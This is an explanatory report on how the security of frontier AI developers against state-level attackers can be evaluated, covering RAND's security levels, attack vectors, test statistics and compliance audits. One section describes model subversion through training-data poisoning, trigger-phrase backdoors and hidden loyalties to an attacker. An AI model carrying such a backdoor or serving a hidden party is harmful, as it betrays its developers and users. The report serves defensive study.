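# Evaluating the security of frontier AI systems against state-level attackers

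## What is protected, and against which attackers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold things that foreign intelligence services may want to steal or tamper with. Securing a frontier AI system means protecting the model, the research behind it, and the computers, buildings and people that produce it. Evaluating that security means finding out whether the defences would hold against an attacker of a given strength. It is hard to evaluate defences against the strongest attackers because states keep their best methods secret, and a developer that has never noticed an intrusion may have missed one.

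This report uses several terms from ordinary computer security. An audit is a check, usually by an outside assessor, of whether an organisation has the protective measures (called controls) that a standard lists. A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems. A red team is an authorised group that imitates an attacker pursuing a goal, such as copying a particular file, by any path the rules allow. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed. An insider is someone whose position already gives them access, such as a disgruntled employee or a researcher bribed by a foreign intelligence service.

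Two other kinds of testing have similar names, but neither shows whether an intruder could steal the model itself. Developers test how well their models can hack other people's systems, and they test whether users can jailbreak a model, which means getting it to answer requests it was meant to refuse. A model that refuses every forbidden request can still be stolen from a poorly secured server, and whoever copies it can run it without the developer's restrictions.

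### What a state would want

The obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, provides a widely used framework for protecting them. The weights are the product of the whole training process, including computing power that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could use the model without repeating that process, but would still need its architecture, which can perhaps be inferred from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

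Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They fill terabytes, so their exfiltration (getting them out of the system that holds them) is easier to spot or block than the theft of a short document. Hardly anyone needs to read the raw file, since most work can go through interfaces that resist copying. But customers expect the model to be online, so the developer can't lock the only copy in a disconnected vault. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

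Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 such advances halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. A valuable insight may fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a casual conversation. It exists in source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so there is no single server to guard. Stolen weights work immediately, whereas a stolen training recipe is of little direct use without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out. An adversary who has those can apply the recipe to every model it trains afterwards.

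A state might also prefer to alter the model rather than steal it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. In the most ambitious version, the model would have a secret loyalty and work towards the attacker's ends without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged this beyond the models of the time but possible soon.

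An attacker can tamper with a model without stealing anything, and sometimes without breaking in. Developers collect training text from public sources, where an attacker can plant text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but subversion is harder to find because it lies in learned behaviour rather than in code that a scanner could flag. RAND's framework covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity. A high rating on RAND's scale is therefore weak evidence of protection against poisoned training data, even if many of the same controls would also hinder an intruder who wanted to edit the weights.

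An attacker can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Securing the servers that hold the weights does not prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the same channels as customers.

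### Five classes of operation and five levels of security

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations by the resources behind them, on a scale of operational capacity from OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
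| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far smaller means and significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
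| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, plus the same kinds of state resources |

Each row gives a rough upper limit for its class, and each class includes the capacities of the classes below it. The scale sorts operations rather than countries, so one intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. OC3 groups criminal gangs with lone employees because RAND thinks robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

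The security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror this scale. RAND defines each by the class of operation that a system at that level should thwart:

| Level | A system that … |
|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1) |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attacks are untargeted or of moderate effort (OC2) |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) |
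| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4) |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions (OC5) |

SL4 means that a system is likely to stop most operations of one class, so some will get through. SL5 is a weaker kind of statement, because it requires only that a claim of protection be plausible. Stopping most attempts also protects less well against an attacker who can keep trying. If a defence stops nine attempts in ten and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts on one target are not independent, since both sides learn from each, but a state that can try again still has an advantage that the success rate of a single attempt does not reflect.

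RAND also attached a benchmark to every level, and people often confuse the two. A system meets a level if most operations of the corresponding class would fail against it. The benchmark is a list of the measures RAND estimated to be the minimum for that outcome, based on expert judgements of which attacks each class can carry out. The SL4 list, for example, includes confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware designed to shield it even from the machine's operator. The SL5 list includes keeping stored weights on a completely isolated network. RAND stated explicitly that these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could implement every measure on the SL4 list and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine, and another could achieve the SL4 outcome by different means.

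A statement that a company "is at SL3" is therefore ambiguous, because the assessor may have completed a checklist or judged the outcome. This ambiguity applies to the rating in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, a second-hand account of a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top level, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *AI Security Priorities* that no company can address the threats from states alone.

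### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

To connect attackers with defences, RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND found evidence that most of the vectors had been used in real attacks. It included others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts reported cases that never became public. It then used interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to score how feasible each vector was for each class of operation. The table gives one example from each category.

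| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Intentional backdoors in its algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
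| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | Additional, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Side channels, such as a machine's leaked emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Outside code that the developer builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
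| Human intelligence (5) | Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, if carried out by whichever actor in the class was most capable of that attack. Where a vector exists to defeat one particular defence, they assumed that the target had that defence. They counted an operation as a success if it achieved a step that directly helps towards stealing the weights, and they also considered the attacker's willingness to act, given the cost and risk. The 5 for social engineering therefore does not mean that a state has a more than 80 per cent chance of getting the weights. The scores also do not show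 the chances of success against a developer at SL3 or SL4, which an evaluator would most like to know.

The numbers are also imprecise because most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures, so RAND describes the result as a conceptual centre of mass, not an average. RAND also gave reasons to think the table understates the threat. Many national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch overstates what another attack costs them.

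Some of the scores are probably out of date too. RAND's experts gave distillation a 2 for OC3 and OC4 (a 20 to 40 per cent chance), and RAND marked it as a technique that could change very rapidly. Two years later the US agencies described companies doing it on an industrial scale. The two judgements may not be comparable, since acquiring many of a model's abilities falls short of reproducing the model. This problem does not arise with social engineering. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal logins, though the targets were AI policy experts and not a developer's engineers.

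For anyone concerned with states, the most useful part of the table is where the scores diverge. RAND counts eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They are:

- intentional backdoors in the access control system
- model extraction (reconstructing a model by querying it)
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of physical hardware security
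- armed break-in
- candidate placement
- organisational leverage attacks, which work through whoever has influence over the company

The score table has a ninth row that fits the description, military takeover, which scores above 1 only at OC5. A company that has prepared thoroughly for criminals may have done nothing about any of these attacks, and a conventional test of its network would not cover most of them.

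### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and low security levels. On SL3 they differed over details, with some wanting a slightly stricter list of measures and others a slightly looser one. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, including states, while others held that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, most of the SL4 and SL5 measures are a waste of money, because they are unnecessary in the first case and ineffective in the second.

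The experts' disagreements probably come partly from what each had been in a position to see. Their views varied little on digital attacks but a great deal on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. Side channels and the large-scale use of zero-days were especially contentious. The experts also disagreed on how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts agreed more on what belongs in each benchmark than on which measures contribute most to security, which makes it hard to know what to test first.

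The levels are still useful because they give developers, governments and testers a common way to name the attacker they have in mind. But the definition of SL4 is much firmer than anyone's knowledge of how to achieve it, and more interviews of the same kind seem unlikely to supply the missing knowledge.

### The extension to algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the framework to insights in July 2026, after a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. They kept the five classes of operation and the nine categories, and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are new, most of them because people can see or say an insight. For example, an attacker can draw it out of an employee in conversation or read it off a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several vectors, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, as feasible even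 for OC1.

The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same five classes and add measures to those for weights. From SL2 up, RAND's benchmark requires weights to stay on servers and off laptops. Ideas can't be confined this way because researchers must discuss them to use them, so the insight levels rely on compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person or machine holds. At ISL2, staff informally share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. ISL3 requires formal compartments with access lists, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically, so that a spy who gets hired can still reach only one domain. At ISL5, nobody works across the top compartments or remotely on the insights, and the measures include on-site living quarters.

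Opinions on soundproofed and electromagnetically shielded rooms also varied with professional background. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. In the wider argument over costs, both sides agreed that strict measures are expensive and add security. They disagreed about whether a given company's insights justify the disruption, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to the company. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights, in which case a single security level would not describe both.

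## What a passed or failed test shows

Saying that a system meets SL4 means predicting that most standard operations by a capable state would fail against it. Evaluators can't check that directly without waiting for such operations and learning how they went, so they attack the system themselves, or hire someone to do it, and draw conclusions from the result.

If a team copies the weights out of a system, it has refuted the claim that such a team can't. If the attack fails, the system may be secure, or the team may have lacked the skill, time or luck to find an opening that exists. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, generalizes this point. People can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the harm may still be to come. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for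 fifteen years without incident, but someone could still guess it tomorrow.

### Which attackers a result covers

RAND's classes of operation are cumulative, so if two freelance testers with a few thousand dollars reach the weights, an intelligence service presumably could too, and any claim to SL2 or above is doubtful. If ten experienced professionals fail after several months of trying, that is decent evidence that the system can resist attackers of their strength or less, but very little evidence that it can resist a service with a thousand people and a stock of zero-days. Few testers outside government could imitate a top-priority state operation, so when a system passes a test at the top of the scale, the testers will usually have been weaker than the attacker they were imitating.

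A successful attack also counts against a claim only if the test's conditions and outcome match the claim. A team that started with an employee's login has shown what an intruder with a login could do. The outcome matters in an incident from April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, treats this as perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses, yet rates the security of frontier developers as broadly equivalent to SL3. The two statements are compatible because RAND's levels are about a model's weights, and using a model is different from copying its weights. But the incident refutes any claim that only approved users could reach the model.

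SL4 only requires stopping *most* operations of that class, so one breach doesn't strictly refute a claim to meet it. If exactly half of all operations succeeded, five successes in a row would still happen about 3 per cent of the time. In practice, a single success is usually stronger evidence than this calculation suggests, because whoever finds a working route can reuse it until someone closes it.

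A successful attack also shows that earlier tests missed a flaw. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that evaluators must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own, one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Chrome alone has about 3.5 billion users, and Google has a red team that Böhme describes as widely considered the best in the world, yet years of expert testing had left flaws that one outsider could find. Böhme advises fixing both the system and the testing method that missed the flaw after every such discovery. If a developer fixes only the system, its next test will have the same blind spot.

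### How much a failed attack is worth

Numbers help show how strong the evidence from a failed attack is. All inputs to the calculations in this section are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

If testers of a fixed kind have a chance *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that they fail *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A conventional 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

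| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if ten attempts all fail, each of which might be a long operation by a skilled team, the true success rate could still be as high as one in four. More attempts would narrow this estimate only for attackers like the testers, and a state with better tools may have a quite different success rate. Ten attempts by one team with one set of tools may also provide evidence closer to that from a single attempt than from ten independent ones.

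A second calculation accounts for the tester being less capable than the attacker. Suppose an evaluator starts out 80 per cent sure that a state could breach a system, and that no test team can breach a system the state cannot. The evaluator hires a team that would miss a real opening 70 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such systems, the state could breach 80, and the team would fail on 56 of those. The team would also fail on all 20 that the state could not breach. The state could therefore breach 56 of the 76 systems on which the team fails, so if the team fails, the evaluator should still be 74 per cent sure that the state could get in.

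A team that would miss a real opening only 20 per cent of the time would fail in 16 cases where the state could break in and 20 where it could not. Its failure would therefore lower the evaluator's confidence that the state could break in to 16 in 36, or 44 per cent. Both teams would report that they did not get in, but this team's report would lower that confidence by 36 percentage points and the other team's by only 6.

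Hiring more weak teams could make up the difference if their misses were independent, though it would take five failures in a row to push the figure below 44 per cent. But if the teams all miss the opening for the same reason, such as not having the zero-day that the state holds, the later failures add no evidence. Readers of a test report therefore need the miss rate more than any other number, but it is hard to measure. A developer could estimate it by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the team finds, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

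In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot call on security researchers to use what philosophers of science call severe tests, which are real attempts to refute a belief instead of collecting support for it. One of their examples is the rule that passwords must contain digits and special characters. The rule rested on an assumption that users would respond by choosing random-looking strings. The assumption seemed reasonable, but for three decades after 1978 hardly anyone checked it, partly because systems stored passwords in a scrambled form that made checking difficult. When researchers finally measured the rule's effect, they found that it had not done what its supporters predicted.

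Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reply in *Practicing a Science of Security* that this tradition relies too heavily on falsification, the idea that science advances by refuting claims. They point out that philosophers have largely moved past it, and that it gives no guidance on how to design a reliable observation. Researchers can also learn by repeating an observation, varying it and looking for corroboration, and on this view security is already a science, though its results are unsatisfactory. The calculation with the two teams partly supports them, since a failed attack can justify a large change in opinion without proving anything. But how large that change should be depends on the miss rate, which someone still has to find out.

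### Claims that a test could refute

Some security claims are worded so loosely that no test could show them to be false. Herley gives the example of a warning that applies "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". If no attack comes, its absence can always be explained by saying that no attacker was motivated enough. A prediction that a system will be breached is also impossible to refute unless it includes a date, because the breach could still happen later.

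RAND's attacker classes are useful here because they specify people, time and money. A test could refute the claim that ten professionals with $1 million could not copy the weights from a given system within six months. SL5 is harder to test because it is defined by whether someone could plausibly claim the system is protected, and it is not obvious what result would rule that out.

Herley also separates claims that a set of measures is enough from claims that a measure is necessary. A successful attack refutes a claim that the measures are enough. Refuting a claim of necessity would require a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Lists of measures therefore tend to grow, because an attack can be a reason to add a measure but no observation can show that one is unnecessary.

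RAND's benchmarks are subject to this problem because they are lists of minimum measures. The problem may also help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so deeply about SL4 and SL5. Herley argues that when no observation can settle a disagreement, people can only compare how plausible they find each other's assumptions.

Comparing the records of companies with and without a measure may not help either. Lifeboats, for example, make no difference to what passengers experience unless the ship sinks. Herley suggests stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, then looking at what happens under them. For a backup defence, that means testing it as if the main defence had already failed.

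### Many operations against one target

Persistence helps attackers even against a defence much stronger than the one in the earlier example, which stopped nine attempts in ten. If each operation has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Twenty attempts on a valuable target is plausible, since two states that each tried five times a year would reach that number in two years.

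As in that example, the figure is correct only if the operations succeed or fail independently. If all 20 operations rely on one method that the developer happens to block, the total risk is much closer to 2 per cent. If the state learns from its failures and the developer does not, the risk is higher than 33 per cent.

Testing the whole system repeatedly is therefore a hard way to establish safety. Testers would have to fail 149 times in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they succeed less than 2 per cent of the time, and a 2 per cent rate still produces the one-in-three risk over 20 operations. To hold that risk to 5 per cent, a developer would have to keep the attacker's success rate to about 0.26 per cent per operation. Demonstrating that with the same confidence would take nearly 1,200 consecutive failures, all by teams as capable as the state.

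### Independent layers and shared flaws

To protect against attackers with unexpected abilities, RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Two layers are meant to withstand an occasional zero-day, while four or eight are meant for attackers who have many zero-days or can produce them quickly.

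Layering defences greatly reduces risk if the layers are independent. An attacker who beats each of four layers 10 per cent of the time would then beat all four in one of every 10,000 operations (0.1⁴). But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the layers share a flaw that opens all of them at once, the overall risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5 per cent, roughly 500 times higher.

| Level | Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
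|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 5.95% |
| SL4 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.01% |
| SL5 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | 5.00% |

Once a shared flaw is possible, going from two layers to eight barely reduces the risk. The table makes small numbers of layers look better than they would against a stronger attacker, because it assumes a 10 per cent chance of beating each layer. An attacker who beats each layer half the time would get through four independent layers in about 6 per cent of operations and through eight in 0.4 per cent, which is a reason to want more layers against stronger states. But extra layers cannot bring the risk below the chance of a shared flaw.

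Shared flaws can be mundane. Two layers may accept logins from the same sign-on system, run on the same model of chip, or have one administrator who can reconfigure both. RAND's list for SL1 recommends a single sign-on system because it leaves attackers fewer places to try. A team that later builds four layers on top of that system has to make sure that an attacker who takes it over can't get through all four.

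RAND also recommends testing each layer separately and counting the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security. Thirty attempts without a breach against each of four layers, 120 in all, would put the upper bound on each layer's failure rate at about 10 per cent and so lend rough support to the figure of one in 10,000 for the whole system. Attacking the complete system would take about 30,000 attempts without a breach to support the same figure. But the smaller number of attempts is enough only if the layers fail independently. Testing them one at a time can't confirm this, so someone also has to trace what they have in common.

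The count of layers can mislead in two more ways. First, what looks like one layer may depend on many parts. Gekker and colleagues note that even the most advanced deployments of confidential computing rely on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. If there were 30 such components, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be 26 per cent. Second, an attacker may be able to bypass the layers entirely, because eight layers on the main server do not protect a forgotten copy of the weights elsewhere.

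### Why there is so little to check against

Doctors can check a diagnostic test against what later happens to the patient. Evaluators of security against state-level attackers can rarely check their tests this way, because they seldom learn whether an attacker got in or could have.

Flaws can stay hidden for years. RAND reports that many attackers find zero-days years before anyone reports them, and concludes that capable actors probably hold several at any time. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, for months before its disclosure in 2014. Some flaws go unnoticed even though they are easy to observe. Böhme describes a tool that Google introduced in 2018 for cropping images on Android phones. In 2023 researchers found that the cropped files still contained the parts users had cut away, so for five years people who cropped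 a picture to hide a card number might have been sending the number anyway.

Intrusions are at least as hard to detect. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service has good reason to hide the theft so that it can come back. A company that would miss 70 per cent of state intrusions is in the same position as the weaker testing team. If there was an 80 per cent chance that a state had broken in, a year without an alarm lowers it only to 74 per cent. The absence of a known breach is therefore weak evidence that none happened, unless the company can show that it would have noticed one.

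Publicly known incidents are probably a poor sample of all incidents. Besides the Mythos Preview case, *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and two accidental exposures at Anthropic in March 2026, one of which included the source code for its programming tool Claude Code. Accidental exposures tend to be discovered more often than careful thefts by a state, because anyone can see the exposed material. A count of known incidents therefore underrepresents espionage relative to carelessness.

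Near misses would be informative too, but defenders often don't learn of them. If an attacker gives up one step short of the weights, the company may see no sign of the operation. Decoys can help a little. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to touch, so that opening the copy sets off an alarm, but it adds that many experts think such traps are ineffective. Companies that notice a near miss have reasons to keep quiet, and Gekker and colleagues propose a system for sharing near misses as well as incidents, with legal protection for those who report in good faith.

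Gekker and co-authors also call for research into whether security assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same verdict, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. Gekker and two of the co-authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the company's market. This research, however, could just as easily embarrass the industry by showing that its assessments don't work.

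Comparing scores with later incidents would be the most convincing of these studies and the hardest to carry out. Herley notes that if an attack strikes one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure helps. There are few frontier developers, and the thefts that matter most may never appear in the data. Researchers could start by planting weaknesses in a system to test whether assessors find flaws, and by having two teams assess the same system separately to test whether they agree.

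## Compliance audits

A compliance audit checks an organisation against a standard. Audits are more common than testing a system by attacking it, which takes skilled people and covers only the routes they try. The assessor doesn't have to break in, so an audit can cover things that few testers attack, such as how a company vets new employees or how fast it cancels the accounts of people who leave. But the assessor judges the defences by the standard, so how well the result reflects security against a state depends on how well the standard's writers guessed what the state would do.

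### Four common standards

Technology companies most often present SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Suppliers to the US government also deal with SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and FedRAMP, the programme federal agencies use to approve cloud services.

| Standard | Form of the result | What a good result attests |
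|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A report with an accounting firm's opinion | The controls that the company describes meet the accounting profession's criteria for security, plus any of four optional topics |
| ISO 27001 | A certificate from a certification body | The company runs a management system for finding and treating its information-security risks |
| NIST SP 800-53 | None of its own | Nothing by itself, because other programmes choose controls from the catalogue and assess those |
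| FedRAMP High | A government authorisation | An assessor tested about 400 controls from SP 800-53, and officials accepted the remaining risk |

ISO 27001 mainly covers how a company manages information security. The company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to address them, and may leave out controls listed in the standard's annex if it gives a reason. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different defences.

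Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks, such as "organization-defined frequency", which each organisation or programme fills in for itself. NIST also revises the catalogue as attacks change. A 2025 revision dealt with software updates and patches, and Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security* predicted that the new text would influence FedRAMP and other federal requirements.

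The word "High" in FedRAMP High describes how much harm a loss of the data would cause, not which attackers the service can resist. Unlike RAND's security levels, none of these standards specifies a class of operation that should fail.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a developer says that nobody can copy its model weights without two people's approval. SP 800-53 contains a control for this, called dual authorization, so the developer can ask an assessor to check it. The first step is to choose the standard, which the developer usually does itself unless a customer or regulator already requires one.

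The developer and the assessor then agree on the audit's scope, meaning the systems, sites and teams it will cover. This choice can determine the result. During a long training run, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let it resume after a crash. A late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that existing standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints. If the scope includes the server that holds the finished weights but leaves out checkpoint storage, the developer could pass the dual-authorization requirement even if any engineer can copy a checkpoint alone.

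Next the assessor reads documents, such as the access policy, network diagrams and the list of people who can approve a copy. The assessor then interviews engineers about how they handle a request in practice, because a policy may describe a procedure that staff abandoned months ago. An engineer might mention that the on-call administrator can approve requests alone at night.

The assessor can now ask three separate questions about the control:

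- Does it exist? The company has a written rule, and the software has an approval step.
- Is it well designed? One person can't hold both approving accounts, no administrator can switch the step off, and every route to the weights passes through it.
- Did it work over a period? The records show two genuine approvals each time someone copied the weights during, say, the past year.

A "yes" to the first question is much weaker evidence than a "yes" to all three, but certificates and summaries often don't make clear which questions the assessor asked. SOC 2 reports do separate them by type. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, which accompany an industry list of AI controls, start with the simplest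 check, in which the auditor confirms that the company has policies specifically for model assurance and tracks their versions.

Assessors normally answer the third question by examining a sample of records. Suppose the developer's staff copied weights 2,000 times in a year and skipped the second approval 20 times, or 1 per cent of the total. An assessor who picks 25 records at random has about a 78 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99²⁵). If all 25 are in order, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of skipped approvals is still about 11 per cent, by the same formula that applied to failed attacks. This is reasonable evidence that staff generally follow the rule. However, a spy needs only one exception, and a sample of 25 has about a 1 in 80 chance of including one particular record out of 2,000.

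The sample also comes from a list that the company produces. Good assessors check that the list is complete, for instance by comparing it with a separate log. But someone who copies the weights without going through the approval software may leave no record in either the list or the log, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal the copying.

After the checks, the assessor reports the findings and the company writes a corrective plan that gives each problem an owner and a deadline. Some problems can remain unfixed when the company gets its result. An ISO 27001 certification body will withhold the certificate over a major fault but may accept a plan for fixing minor ones. A SOC 2 auditor can list exceptions and still give a favourable opinion, which is one reason to read the report and not just the company's announcement of it.

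ISO 27001 certificates last three years, with smaller audits in between. Companies usually commission a new SOC 2 report every year, and FedRAMP adds regular scans for known flaws to its annual assessment. Even so, an AI data centre may change a great deal between audits. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, note that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI developers update models frequently and spread their data over many storage systems. They call for automated, real-time logging wherever anyone handles the data. An assessor could then examine every recorded event instead of 25, but would still miss any event the system did not record.

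### From a threat to a control

Assessors take the list of controls as given, so the method used to choose those controls matters. RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of operation. RAND then placed the measures against each attack in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. It adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, partly because some measures depend on others and partly because a system needs overlapping defences in case one fails.

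Side-channel attacks are an example of this rule. A computer gives off faint radio signals and draws varying amounts of power as it runs, and an attacker who measures these can sometimes work out what it is processing. RAND's experts scored such attacks 1 for the three weakest classes, 2 for standard state operations (OC4) and 3 for top-priority ones (OC5). The first score above 1 is at OC4, so the countermeasure belongs in SL4. The SL4 benchmark calls for protecting stored weights against eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". TEMPEST is the US government's name for spying through such emissions and for the defences against it. The rule doesn't account for SL4 covering only the simplest of these attacks, which looks like a judgement about what is proportionate against a standard operation.

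The phrase "simplest attacks" still gives an assessor little to test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets measurable requirements for the same threat. It starts from an SP 800-53 control that requires organisations to follow national policy on emissions, and adds that rooms must have radio shielding and filtered power supplies. Racks that hold the most sensitive models must have enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, or an equivalent. A reduction of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. An assessor can test whether an enclosure meets this figure by putting a transmitter inside it and a receiver outside.

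An audit can establish quite precisely that a rack reaches 100 decibels, but whether that would stop a state is an expert's estimate. Thiergart and colleagues list the figure among their open questions, since a weaker specification might be enough.

Judgement plays a larger part at the top of the scale than the rule suggests. Applying the rule mechanically to all 38 attack vectors in RAND's table gives this distribution:

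| Lowest class that scores above 1 | Number of vectors | Level that the rule assigns |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | SL1 |
| OC2 | 5 | SL2 |
| OC3 | 14 | SL3 |
| OC4 | 8 | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1 (military takeover) | SL5 |

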